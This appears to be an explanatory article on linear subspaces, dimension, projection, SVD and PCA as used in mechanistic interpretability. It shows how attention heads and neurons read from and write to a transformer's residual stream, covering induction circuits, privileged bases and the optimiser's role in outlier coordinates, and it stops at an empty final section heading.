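# Linear subspaces and dimension in reading neural network representations

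## Vectors, subspaces and dimension

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its intermediate results are lists of numbers, called vectors. All the vectors that could occur at one point in the network form a space. A linear subspace is a flat part of that space that passes through zero, such as a line or a plane, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, use these ideas to work out from the weights which parts of a network can pass information to which others, and to find where in the space the network represents a given concept.

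Early work took the simpler approach of studying the numbers one at a time. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers moved on because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, while some concepts correspond to a direction in the space or to a low-dimensional curved surface in it. They define a feature as a geometric structure in that space that predicts a concept and causally affects the associated behaviour, and they leave its exact shape open. Directions and flat subspaces are the simplest shapes it could have.

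### Activations and the transformer

If a layer's three neurons produce 0.2, 0 and 1.7, the layer's output is the vector (0.2, 0, 1.7). The vector that a network computes at one point, for one position of the input, is usually called an activation. The only operations needed at first are addition, which adds two vectors entry by entry, and scaling, which multiplies every entry of a vector by the same number.

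Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix assigns each token a vector of d numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer adds to the sum twice. First, its attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes a vector from the streams at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the stream at the current position, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Then the neurons of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) act on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the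 stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

Barez and colleagues write the running sum as a formula. The stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)],

where h(0) is the embedding and each bracket holds what one layer has added. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that most transformers apply before each layer takes its input. For any one input this step amounts, to a good approximation, to a fixed linear map and shift, which neighbouring weights can absorb, together with multiplication by a single number.

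The number d is the width of the stream, which is 768 in the small version of the language model GPT-2. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A single attention head works with far fewer dimensions, often 64 or 128.

### Dot products

The dot product of two vectors x and y of the same length is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

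x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d.

The length of a vector, written |x|, is the square root of x · x, which is Pythagoras's theorem for d coordinates. The dot product x · y also equals |x||y| cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and y. Two nonzero vectors are orthogonal, or at a right angle, when their dot product is zero. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are orthogonal because (1, 0, 0) · (0, 1, 1) = 0.

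An MLP neuron's weighted sum is the dot product of its input weights and the residual stream. Adding a vector orthogonal to those weights to the stream does not change the sum. Much of the analysis of transformers extends this observation from one neuron to whole matrices.

### Span, basis and subspace

A linear combination of vectors is a sum of scaled copies of them. For example, the linear combinations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are the vectors a(1, 0, 0) + b(0, 1, 1) = (a, b, b), for all numbers a and b. The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their linear combinations. In this example, the span is a plane in three-dimensional space, consisting of all vectors whose last two entries are equal.

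Adding (2, 3, 3) to the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) does not enlarge their span, since (2, 3, 3) = 2(1, 0, 0) + 3(0, 1, 1). Vectors are linearly independent when none of them is a combination of the others. Independent vectors that span a space form a basis of it, and every vector in the space is a combination of the basis vectors in exactly one way. A plane has infinitely many bases, but each contains two vectors. All bases of a space have the same number of vectors, and this number is the dimension of the space. Axler gives the proof in *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that is free online.

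A subspace is a set of vectors that contains the zero vector, the sum of any two of its members, and every multiple of each member. Any span is a subspace. The vectors of the form (a, b, b) are a subspace, because adding two of them or scaling one keeps the last two entries equal.

If the plane is shifted by (0, 0, 1), it fails the test. The shifted plane contains the vectors (a, b, b + 1), whose last entry exceeds the middle one by 1. When two of them are added, the last entry of the sum exceeds the middle one by 2, so the sum lies outside the shifted plane. The zero vector also lies outside it. In their textbook on mathematics for machine learning, Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong (2019) call such a set an affine subspace, which is formed by adding a fixed support point to every vector in a subspace. They warn that writing on machine learning does not always distinguish "linear" from "affine".

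The mean of real activations is usually some way from zero, which can add a dimension to their span. Suppose a model produces (10, 1, 1), (10, −1, −1), (10, 2, 2) and (10, −2, −2) on four inputs. These points lie on one line, but the line doesn't pass through zero, so their span is the whole plane of vectors (a, b, b). Subtracting their mean, (10, 0, 0), is called centring. It gives (0, 1, 1), (0, −1, −1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, −2, −2), which span only a line. Analysts often centre activations first because this removes a direction along which the activations don't differ. The mean still reaches the next layer, however, so an analysis of centred activations describes how inputs differ but leaves out what they share.

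Two subspaces U and W can overlap. The vectors that belong to both form a subspace, their intersection, and the sums of a vector from U and a vector from W form another, written U + W. The dimensions obey

dim(U + W) = dim U + dim W − dim(U ∩ W).

Two planes through zero in three-dimensional space must share at least a line, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. In a stream of width 768, two subspaces of dimension 64 can share only zero. Sharing only zero is a weaker condition than being orthogonal. For example, the line from zero through (1, 0) and the line from zero through (1, 0.1) meet only at zero but point in almost the same direction. Counting shared dimensions misses this near-overlap, so detecting it requires measuring the angles between the subspaces.

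### What a matrix keeps and what it discards

A matrix A with m rows and n columns turns a vector x of n numbers into a vector Ax of m numbers. Each entry of Ax is the dot product of one row of A with x. Equivalently, Ax is a linear combination of the columns of A, with the entries of x as the coefficients.

The row picture describes the inputs to A. The row space is the span of the rows, a subspace of the n-dimensional input space, and the null space is the set of all x for which Ax = 0. Since Ax = 0 means that x has a zero dot product with every row, the null space consists of exactly the vectors orthogonal to the row space. The column picture describes the outputs. The column space is the span of the columns, which is the set of all outputs A can produce. Its dimension is the rank of A, and the row space always has the same dimension, even when A is not square.

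Deisenroth and colleagues work through the matrix with rows (1, 2, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which maps four numbers to two. Its rank is 2. Its null space is the span of (0, ½, 1, 0) and (−1, ½, 0, 1), since both vectors have dot product zero with each row. The matrix sends both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1.5, 2, 1) to (2, 2) because they differ by a vector in the null space, so nothing computed from the output can distinguish them.

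The dimensions in this example add up, 2 + 2 = 4, and they always do. The rank-nullity theorem states that for a matrix with n columns

rank + dimension of the null space = n.

An attention head's value matrix maps the residual stream at one position to the values that the head carries to other positions. A value matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns has rank at most 64, so its null space has at least 704 dimensions. Whatever the training data, changes to the stream within that null space cannot affect the head's values. More generally, the row space of any component's input weights is its read subspace, and the column space of its output weights is its write subspace.

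Applying a matrix A and then a matrix B is the same as applying their product BA, whose rank cannot exceed the rank of either factor. A head maps 768 numbers to 64 and then maps those 64 to 768. The product of the matrices for these two steps is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64.

### Orthogonal projection

Given a subspace, any vector x splits in exactly one way into a part that lies in the subspace and a remainder orthogonal to it. The part in the subspace is the orthogonal projection of x, which is the point of the subspace closest to x.

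To compute it, choose a basis of the subspace whose members are orthogonal to one another and have length 1 (an orthonormal basis), and make them the columns of a matrix U. The projection is then Px with

P = UUᵀ,

where Uᵀ, the transpose of U, is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The formula has two steps. Multiplying x by Uᵀ takes the dot product of x with each basis vector, which gives the coordinates of the projection within the subspace. Multiplying these coordinates by U adds up the corresponding amounts of the basis vectors, and the result is a vector in the full space again.

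As an example, project x = (3, 1, 2) onto the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The two vectors are already orthogonal, but (0, 1, 1) has length √2, so divide it by √2. The dot products of x with the two unit vectors are 3 and 3/√2. Rebuilding gives

3(1, 0, 0) + (3/√2)(0, 1/√2, 1/√2) = (3, 1.5, 1.5).

The remainder is (3, 1, 2) − (3, 1.5, 1.5) = (0, −0.5, 0.5). Its dot product with both spanning vectors is zero, so it is perpendicular to the plane. Without the division by √2, the formula would give (3, 3, 3), which lies in the plane but is not the projection. For a basis B that is not orthonormal, the correct formula is P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, where (BᵀB)⁻¹ corrects for the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them.

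The squared length of x is 14, of which the projection accounts for 13.5 and the remainder for 0.5. These two parts always add up to the total, so one can state what share of an activation's squared length lies in a subspace, here about 96 per cent. Projecting a second time changes nothing. The matrix P is the same for every orthonormal basis of the plane, so it depends only on the plane. Subtracting the projection from an activation removes the plane's content and leaves x − Px.

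### The singular value decomposition

Rank alone treats every direction that a matrix responds to as equal, whether the response is large or tiny. The singular value decomposition (SVD) adds the strengths. It writes any matrix A as a sum

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

where r is the rank. The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on lie in the input space, have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, and the same holds for the u vectors in the output space. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are positive numbers.

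Each term is a matrix of rank one. It takes the dot product of an input x with the input direction v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and returns the output direction u scaled by the result.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which Deisenroth and colleagues use to show how a good choice of basis simplifies a matrix, serves as an example. It stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and leaves (1, −1) as it is. Scaled to length 1, these two directions are the singular vectors, with σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1. The two rank-one pieces are

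- 3 times u₁v₁ᵀ, the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5);
- 1 times u₂v₂ᵀ, the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

Their sum is the original matrix. The input and output directions coincide here because the matrix is symmetric, but in general they differ. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) sends (0, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the input direction of its stronger piece is along the second coordinate and the output direction is along the first.

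The decomposition directly gives the subspaces described on the previous pages. The v vectors form an orthonormal basis of the row space, the u vectors form one of the column space, and the input directions orthogonal to all the v vectors make up the null space. The sum of the k strongest pieces is also the best rank-k approximation to A, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries (the Eckart–Young theorem, 1936). In the symmetric example, keeping only the first piece leaves a squared error of 1, out of a total of 2² + 1² + 1² + 2² = 10.

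Singular vectors should be interpreted with caution because the matrix does not fully determine them. The sign of each pair is arbitrary, since negating both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged. When two singular values are equal, only the plane that their vectors span is fixed, and any orthonormal pair in that plane would do equally well. Rounding on a computer also turns exact zeros into very small singular values, so the rank of a real matrix depends on the threshold below which a singular value is treated as zero. Graded measures of dimension avoid that choice.

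### Principal component analysis

The same decomposition applies to data. Suppose we collect N activations, subtract their mean from each, and stack them as the rows of a matrix with N rows and d columns. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the SVD of this matrix. The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the principal components. The activations vary most along v₁, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The variance along component i is σᵢ²/N.

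The activations (12, 2), (8, −2), (11, −1) and (9, 1) have mean (10, 0). Subtracting the mean gives (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first principal component points along (1, 1), with variance 4, and the second along (1, −1), with variance 1, so the first accounts for 80 per cent of the variation. Without centring, the leading singular vector lies within one degree of (1, 0), the direction of the mean, and does not show how the four activations differ.

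Elhage and colleagues applied PCA to the token embeddings and unembeddings of their models. In the wider models, the singular values fell off quickly, so both matrices used only a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. The researchers concluded that most of the stream is available to the layers in between.

PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not match their importance to the network. Activations may vary widely along a direction in the null space of every later network component, but this variation has no effect on the output. The ranking also depends on the units of each coordinate, so multiplying one coordinate by 100 moves the first principal component towards that coordinate's axis.

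### Three meanings of "dimension"

Papers on neural networks use "dimension" in three senses, often within a single paragraph. Four activations are enough to show how they differ: (10, 1, 1), (10, −1, −1), (10, 2, 2) and (10, −2, −2).

"Dimension" sometimes means one entry of a vector, as in "dimension 300 of the residual stream". "Coordinate" is a clearer word for this. Each of the four activations has three coordinates, two of which change from input to input.

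In mathematics, dimension is the size of a space or subspace. The activations are in a space of dimension 3 and span a subspace of dimension 2, or of dimension 1 after centring.

In a third usage, a dimension is a direction along which things vary, as in a "sentiment dimension" or the first ten PCA dimensions. The four activations vary along one such direction, (0, 1, 1), which is not a coordinate because it involves the second and third coordinates equally.

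Confusing coordinates with directions is the most harmful mistake. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Coordinate 300 would hold a different number, but every subspace would keep its dimension and its angles to the others. So when they describe the stream's dimensions as a kind of memory or bandwidth, they mean independent directions, and there is no reason to expect a single piece of information to sit in a single coordinate.

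## How attention heads and neurons read from and write to the residual stream

A component's input and output weights are fixed after training, so we can compute its read and write subspaces without running the model.

### Neurons

A neuron with input weights r, output weights w and nonlinear function g adds g(r · x)w to the stream. Its read subspace is the line through r, and its write subspace is the line through w. In GPT-2 small, changes to the stream in the 767 dimensions orthogonal to r leave r · x unchanged. The nonlinear function only scales w, so the output stays on the line through w. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a rank-one reader and writer.

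*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many recent models use gated MLPs, such as SwiGLU, which have an extra input matrix. A gated neuron takes two dot products with the stream, applies the nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. It therefore reads from a two-dimensional subspace but, like an ungated neuron, writes to a one-dimensional one.

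### Attention heads

A head moves information between positions, so it needs more weights. Let x_j be the stream at position j. In GPT-2 small, the head's matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns. To compute its output at position i, the head goes through four steps:

1. It computes a query W_Q x_i at position i, and a key W_K x_j at every position j up to and including i.
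2. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by √64, is the attention score of that position. A softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights A_ij, which sum to 1.
3. It computes a value W_V x_j at each of these positions and averages the values using the attention weights.
4. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i.

Queries, keys and values are lists of 64 numbers that exist only inside the head. Substituting their definitions into the steps removes them:

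score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) x_j / √64,

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j.

The two products in brackets are usually written W_QK and W_OV. Both are 768 × 768 matrices of rank at most 64. W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it moves from those positions. The products are also better defined than their factors, because applying the same rotation to W_Q and W_K in the 64-dimensional space of queries and keys changes no attention scores. A single row of W_Q therefore has no meaning of its own.

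A head therefore has three read subspaces, each of dimension at most 64. The queries read the stream at the current position, while the keys and values read it at the positions the head can attend to. The subspaces can differ, so a head can select a position by one property and copy another property from it. The column space of W_O is the head's write subspace.

The separation between W_QK and W_OV restricts what a head can compute. Elhage and colleagues found an example in a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLP. One head raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It therefore also had to raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". W_QK sets how strongly "in" or "at" attends back to "keep", and W_OV sets what "keep" contributes once the head attends to it, so no part of the head depends on all three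 words at once.

The researchers also studied what information the heads of such a model move by multiplying W_OV by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other. The resulting table gives each attended token's effect on the score of each possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so they summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the model's 12 heads mainly copied, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables. They warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens when the head attends to them.

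### A four-dimensional example

If a residual stream has four coordinates, all zero, a neuron with output weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and activation 2 changes it to (2, 2, 0, 0).

A later neuron with input weights (1, −1, 0, 0) computes 2 − 2 = 0. The result is zero whatever the first neuron's activation is, even though the later neuron's nonzero weights are on exactly the two coordinates that the first neuron changed. A neuron with input weights (1, 0, 1, 0) shares only one coordinate with the first neuron's output, but it computes 2. Whether a neuron picks up another's output depends on the angle between their directions, so comparing lists of coordinates can be misleading.

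Each reading is a sum over everything that earlier components have added, so it does not identify which component a value came from. The neuron that computes 2 would get the same number if another component had added (0, 0, 2, 0) to an empty stream. If a component adds (0, 0, −2, 0) after the writer, the stream becomes (2, 2, −2, 0) and the reading is 0, although the writer's contribution is still there in full.

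For whole layers, the same calculation multiplies a later layer's input weight matrix by an earlier layer's output weight matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product virtual weights, and they act as a direct connection between the two layers even when other layers lie between them. In the example, the virtual weight is 0 for the reader along (1, −1, 0, 0) and 1 for the reader along (1, 0, 1, 0). A virtual weight of 0 rules out only a direct connection, since a third component could read along (1, 1, 0, 0) and write along (1, −1, 0, 0).

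### Sharing 768 dimensions

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. Each head writes into at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Since 12 × 64 = 768, the heads of a single layer could fill the whole stream if their write subspaces were independent. All 144 heads together have 9,216 output dimensions, 12 times the width of the stream, and the model's 36,864 neurons are 48 times the number of stream dimensions. The heads and neurons therefore have to share directions, which is one reason to expect superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

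Read subspaces are informative for heads and single neurons, but much less so for whole MLP layers. For one head, at least 704 of 768 dimensions have no effect on its values, which is a strong restriction. For an MLP layer, there may be no restriction, because the input weights of 3,072 neurons can easily span all 768 dimensions. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated critical note, points out that if the weights have full rank, it is true but empty to say that the layer is unaffected by anything outside their span.

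Similarly, the unembedding has 50,257 rows, so it can respond to some degree to every direction. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) nevertheless reports that what the heads write contributes little directly to the final prediction. Oskin trained models with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, converted what each layer added to the stream into token scores, and measured the angle between these and the model's final scores. For the attention layers, the angle was 75 to 96 degrees throughout the network. For the MLP layers, it stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55.

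Oskin infers that attention writes into a subspace that the unembedding discards. The angles alone don't establish that, since an addition that raised the scores of unrelated tokens would also be at a right angle to the final scores. Better support comes from an experiment in which Oskin rotated the heads' values by 10 degrees towards the directions that the unembedding reads. This raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The ratio fell to 1.05 when each position kept its own rotated value instead of averaging over positions, so the damage came from the averaging. This fits Oskin's explanation that values kept away from the unembedding's directions can be mixed across positions without blurring the predictions. The result holds for small rotations. At 40 degrees the ratio was only 16, because a rotation that large harms the model in any direction.

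### Persistence and deletion

When a component adds a vector to the residual stream, the vector stays in the sum, so a head in the last layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote. To remove (2, 2, 0, 0), some component has to add (−2, −2, 0, 0).

A single neuron can delete the stream's content along a direction. With input weights (½, ½, 0, 0) and output weights (−1, −1, 0, 0), it reads 2 from the stream (2, 2, 0, 0), and ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged. The neuron then adds (−2, −2, 0, 0), which clears the stream. If the stream holds (−2, −2, 0, 0) instead, the neuron reads −2, ReLU outputs zero, and the stream stays the same. A ReLU neuron like this deletes a direction's content only when that content has one particular sign.

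Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They also found heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose W_OV has large negative eigenvalues, so these heads write back the negative of what they read. They call both findings hints of a kind of memory management. The weights show that these neurons and heads could free up dimensions for later layers, but not how often they do so on ordinary text.

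Layers can also rotate information from one direction to another. Suppose a layer adds (0, 0.1) to a stream holding (1, 0), and adds (−0.1, 0) to a stream holding (0, 1). It then rotates every vector in that plane by about 6 degrees. Oskin found this kind of rotation between successive layers during the first phase of the network's computation. A rotation fitted to ordinary token activations predicted how a separate set of concept vectors moved from one layer to the next, with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect prediction). So the subspace that holds a concept at one layer may not hold it several layers later.

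### The induction circuit

Induction means copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the tokeniser splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" then appears again. The model should predict "urs". A head at the second "D" needs to find the earlier "urs", but the embedding there encodes only "urs", not the "D" before it. Two heads in different layers solve this using separate subspaces.

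1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from "urs" to the position just before it. Its values read the identity of "D" from the directions that the embedding uses. Its output weights write a copy into a different subspace, which we can call P. The stream at "urs" now holds "urs" in the embedding's directions and "D" in P.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, has keys that read P. Its query at the second "D" reads the current token from the embedding's directions. Its W_QK pairs each token's direction in the embedding with the same token's direction in P, so the score is high at "urs".
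3. The induction head's values read "urs" from the embedding's directions at that position. Its output weights write along directions that the unembedding converts into a higher score for "urs".

If the previous-token head wrote its copy of "D" into the same directions as the token embedding, the stream at "urs" would hold a mixture of "D" and "urs". The induction head then could not distinguish a position that follows "D" from the position of "D" itself.

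Wang writes out the algebra. Split the stream at each position into the earlier head's contribution c and everything else, y. Up to the factor √64, the later head's score is

(y_i + c_i)ᵀ W_QK (y_j + c_j) = y_iᵀW_QK y_j + y_iᵀW_QK c_j + c_iᵀW_QK y_j + c_iᵀW_QK c_j.

Induction relies on the term y_iᵀW_QK c_j, in which the query comes from the rest of the stream (y_i) and the key comes from the earlier head's output (c_j). Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. In Q-composition, the term is c_iᵀW_QK y_j, so the query comes from the earlier head and the key from the rest of the stream. In V-composition, the later head computes its values from what the earlier head wrote, so the two heads together move information in two steps.

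Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction circuit in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They tested it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The combined matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, as the explanation requires. A software bug affected their original diagram of which heads read from which. The corrected version shows two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is somewhat larger than the minimal one.

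The same wiring appears in GPT-2 small, which has MLPs and was trained on ordinary text. Wang computed a composition score for every pair of heads, which measures how strongly one head's input weights respond to the other's output weights. Head 11 of layer 4, a previous-token head, had the highest score with the key input of each of the five induction heads.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a model small enough to describe completely. It has two attention layers with one head each, 32 tokens and 32 positions. The task is to read a list of items with their labels and then give the label of one item that appears again. Only four subspaces of the stream are ever active:

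- the token and position embeddings;
- what the first head writes when it reads those embeddings;
- what the second head writes when it reads the embeddings directly;
- what the second head writes when it reads the first head's output.

Each subspace has one direction for every token and one for every position, so it has at most 64 dimensions. When the researchers rewrote the weight matrices in terms of these directions, each matrix was nearly zero except along the diagonal or one line next to it. The first head matches each position with the one before. The second head matches the current token with the token the first head fetched. The output layer reads the token the second head fetched.

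Muşat and colleagues then gave each head's output its own coordinates by appending it to the stream, instead of adding it as a normal transformer does. They proved that under idealised conditions, including weights that start at zero and data with no preferred direction, training can change the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model is. In their experiments, the weights grew large along three of these directions, which correspond to the three matches just described. A model that could learn only those three formed the induction head slightly faster than the unrestricted one. However, appending outputs automatically keeps their subspaces separate, which a normal transformer has to learn to do in a shared stream.

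### Rotating the whole stream

A short calculation shows why rotating the whole stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Let R be the rotation. Replace every activation x by Rx, every output matrix W by RW, and every input matrix W by WRᵀ. A component then reads

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx,

because RᵀR is the identity matrix.

Rotating the first two coordinates of the four-dimensional example by 45 degrees turns the writer's direction (1, 1, 0, 0) into (√2, 0, 0, 0). The reader along (1, −1, 0, 0) becomes (0, −√2, 0, 0), and the reader along (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (1/√2, −1/√2, 1, 0). Their dot products with the writer are still 0 and 1, so the computation is unchanged even though the writer now uses one coordinate instead of two.

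In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a model with 200 million parameters in this way, after replacing its layer normalisation with a version that does not depend on the coordinates. Rotating every matrix changed the loss far less than retraining from a different random seed does. Similarly, Oskin found that models trained with one of thirteen different fixed rotations inserted midway through the network all reached the same quality. Two ordinary models trained from different seeds represented concepts in practically unrelated frames, even after Oskin had aligned their unembeddings.

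### Why single coordinates still stand out

In real models, some coordinates of the residual stream reach much larger values than others, whereas each would hold a similar mixture of everything in the stream if training had no preference among them. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In the 2023 experiments, the stream had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer between 20 and 60 of them exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The entries of the activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation of the same activations it was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depend on the particular coordinates in which the model was trained.

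To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues trained models in which a fixed random rotation separated the stream from the layers. The models learned as well as normal ones. The heavy tails disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates in which the layers compute. When each layer had a different rotation, the tails nearly vanished there too. This counts against limited numerical precision as the explanation, and a separate test ruled out layer normalisation. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training.

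Adam scales the step for each weight separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). On its first step, Adam changes both weights by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam moves along the gradient. The direction of its step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas plain gradient descent moves along the gradient in any coordinates. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses the general case for models whose weights are a product of two matrices. Adam breaks the rotational symmetry of these models, while gradient descent and the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo preserve it.

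A direct test supports the suspicion that Adam causes outlier coordinates. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a LessWrong post, a 12-million-parameter language model developed outlier coordinates when trained with Adam and showed no privileged coordinates when trained with stochastic gradient descent. The test model was very small, and Adam may not be the whole explanation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) presents evidence that outliers are useful for rescaling activations. A very large coordinate increases the divisor in normalisation, which shrinks all the other coordinates. When the researchers gave models an explicit way to rescale activations, the outliers became much smaller, even though the models were still trained with Adam.

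The optimiser also affects how far these findings extend to current models. Muon scales its steps along the singular directions of each gradient matrix, and developers have used it for frontier models including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, according to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026). In a fine-tuning study, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activations had lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks. Developers who use Muon typically still use Adam for the embeddings, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains.

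Outliers affect a small minority of coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rest are special in 12 language models. They ran pairs of models on the same 627 sentences, matched each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, and measured the correlation on sentences not used for the matching. If coordinates were arbitrary, randomly rotating one model's representations would make no difference. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the original coordinates had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. They also had the higher correlation when matched with brain recordings of people reading the sentences, and with grammatical and semantic properties of the input.

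The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found gave much higher correlations than the original coordinates, which is why they call the coordinates "partially canonical". The original coordinates' advantage over random directions was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, especially in the later stages. An analyst can therefore learn a little more from a single coordinate than from a random direction, but far more from a well-chosen direction.

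Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, make a stronger case for raw coordinates. They replaced every entry of the final activation with +1 or −1 according to its sign, and the four models they tested kept 56 to 94 per cent of their top-five accuracy at predicting the next token. Shuffling the signs between coordinates reduced that accuracy to zero. This result does not show that the coordinates are special, because a long vector with normally distributed entries is at an angle of only about 37 degrees to its vector of signs, and this holds in any rotated frame too. Testing whether the coordinates are special would require comparing the signs with those of rotated activations. In another experiment, flipping the signs associated with a concept lowered the scores of its tokens only once the flips covered some 200 to 500 coordinates, so even on this approach a concept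 is spread over many coordinates.

### Normalisation, rotary encoding and shared weights

Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and adds a learned shift. An analyst can get the wrong read direction without first folding every step except the division into the component's input weights. In the four-dimensional example, subtracting the mean turns (2, 2, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). The neuron with input weights (1, 0, 1, 0) then computes 1 − 1 = 0, so it no longer responds to the writer. In 768 dimensions, losing the one direction in which all coordinates are equal usually matters much less.

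The division has a different effect, because its size depends on the whole stream. With a simpler normalisation that only divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, the neuron with input weights (1, 0, 1, 0) reads about 1.4 from (2, 2, 0, 0). If another component adds (0, 0, 0, 10), which is orthogonal to the neuron's input weights, the reading drops to about 0.4. A change in a component's null space can therefore make its readings larger or smaller, but it can't alter their proportions or make a zero reading nonzero.

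*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a vector added to the residual stream will affect the output in a simple way. The stream is a sum, but adding a vector to it changes what every later layer computes, through normalisation, the neurons' nonlinear functions and the attention weights. Read and write subspaces therefore describe possible direct connections, and what happens when a model runs on a given input has to be measured.

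Rotary position encoding complicates W_QK. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so position has its own directions in the stream. Most current models instead rotate the queries and keys inside each head, by an amount that depends on the distance between the two positions. The score becomes

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i − j) W_K x_j / √(head width),

where R(i − j) is the rotation for that distance. The directions that the queries and keys read are the same as before, because the rotation comes after the reading. What changes with distance is which query direction pairs with which key direction. W_QᵀW_K on its own describes only how a position attends to itself, so to analyse a previous-token head one has to include R(1). Information about position still reaches the stream in these models. Wang recovered it by running them on random tokens and averaging the activations at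 each position.

Many current models share key and value weights between heads, an arrangement called grouped-query attention, which saves memory when the model generates text. Llama 3 8B has a stream of width 4,096 and 32 heads of width 128 in each layer, but only 8 sets of key and value weights, each shared by four heads. The four heads in a group have the same read subspaces for keys and values, but each has its own query and output weights, so they can attend to different positions and write to different subspaces. The queries of one layer can still read all 4,096 dimensions, but its values can depend on at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 of them, so the count for GPT-2 small does not apply here. An earlier component that writes into one of the shared key subspaces can influence where all four heads of the group attend.

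## Measuring whether one component reads what another has written

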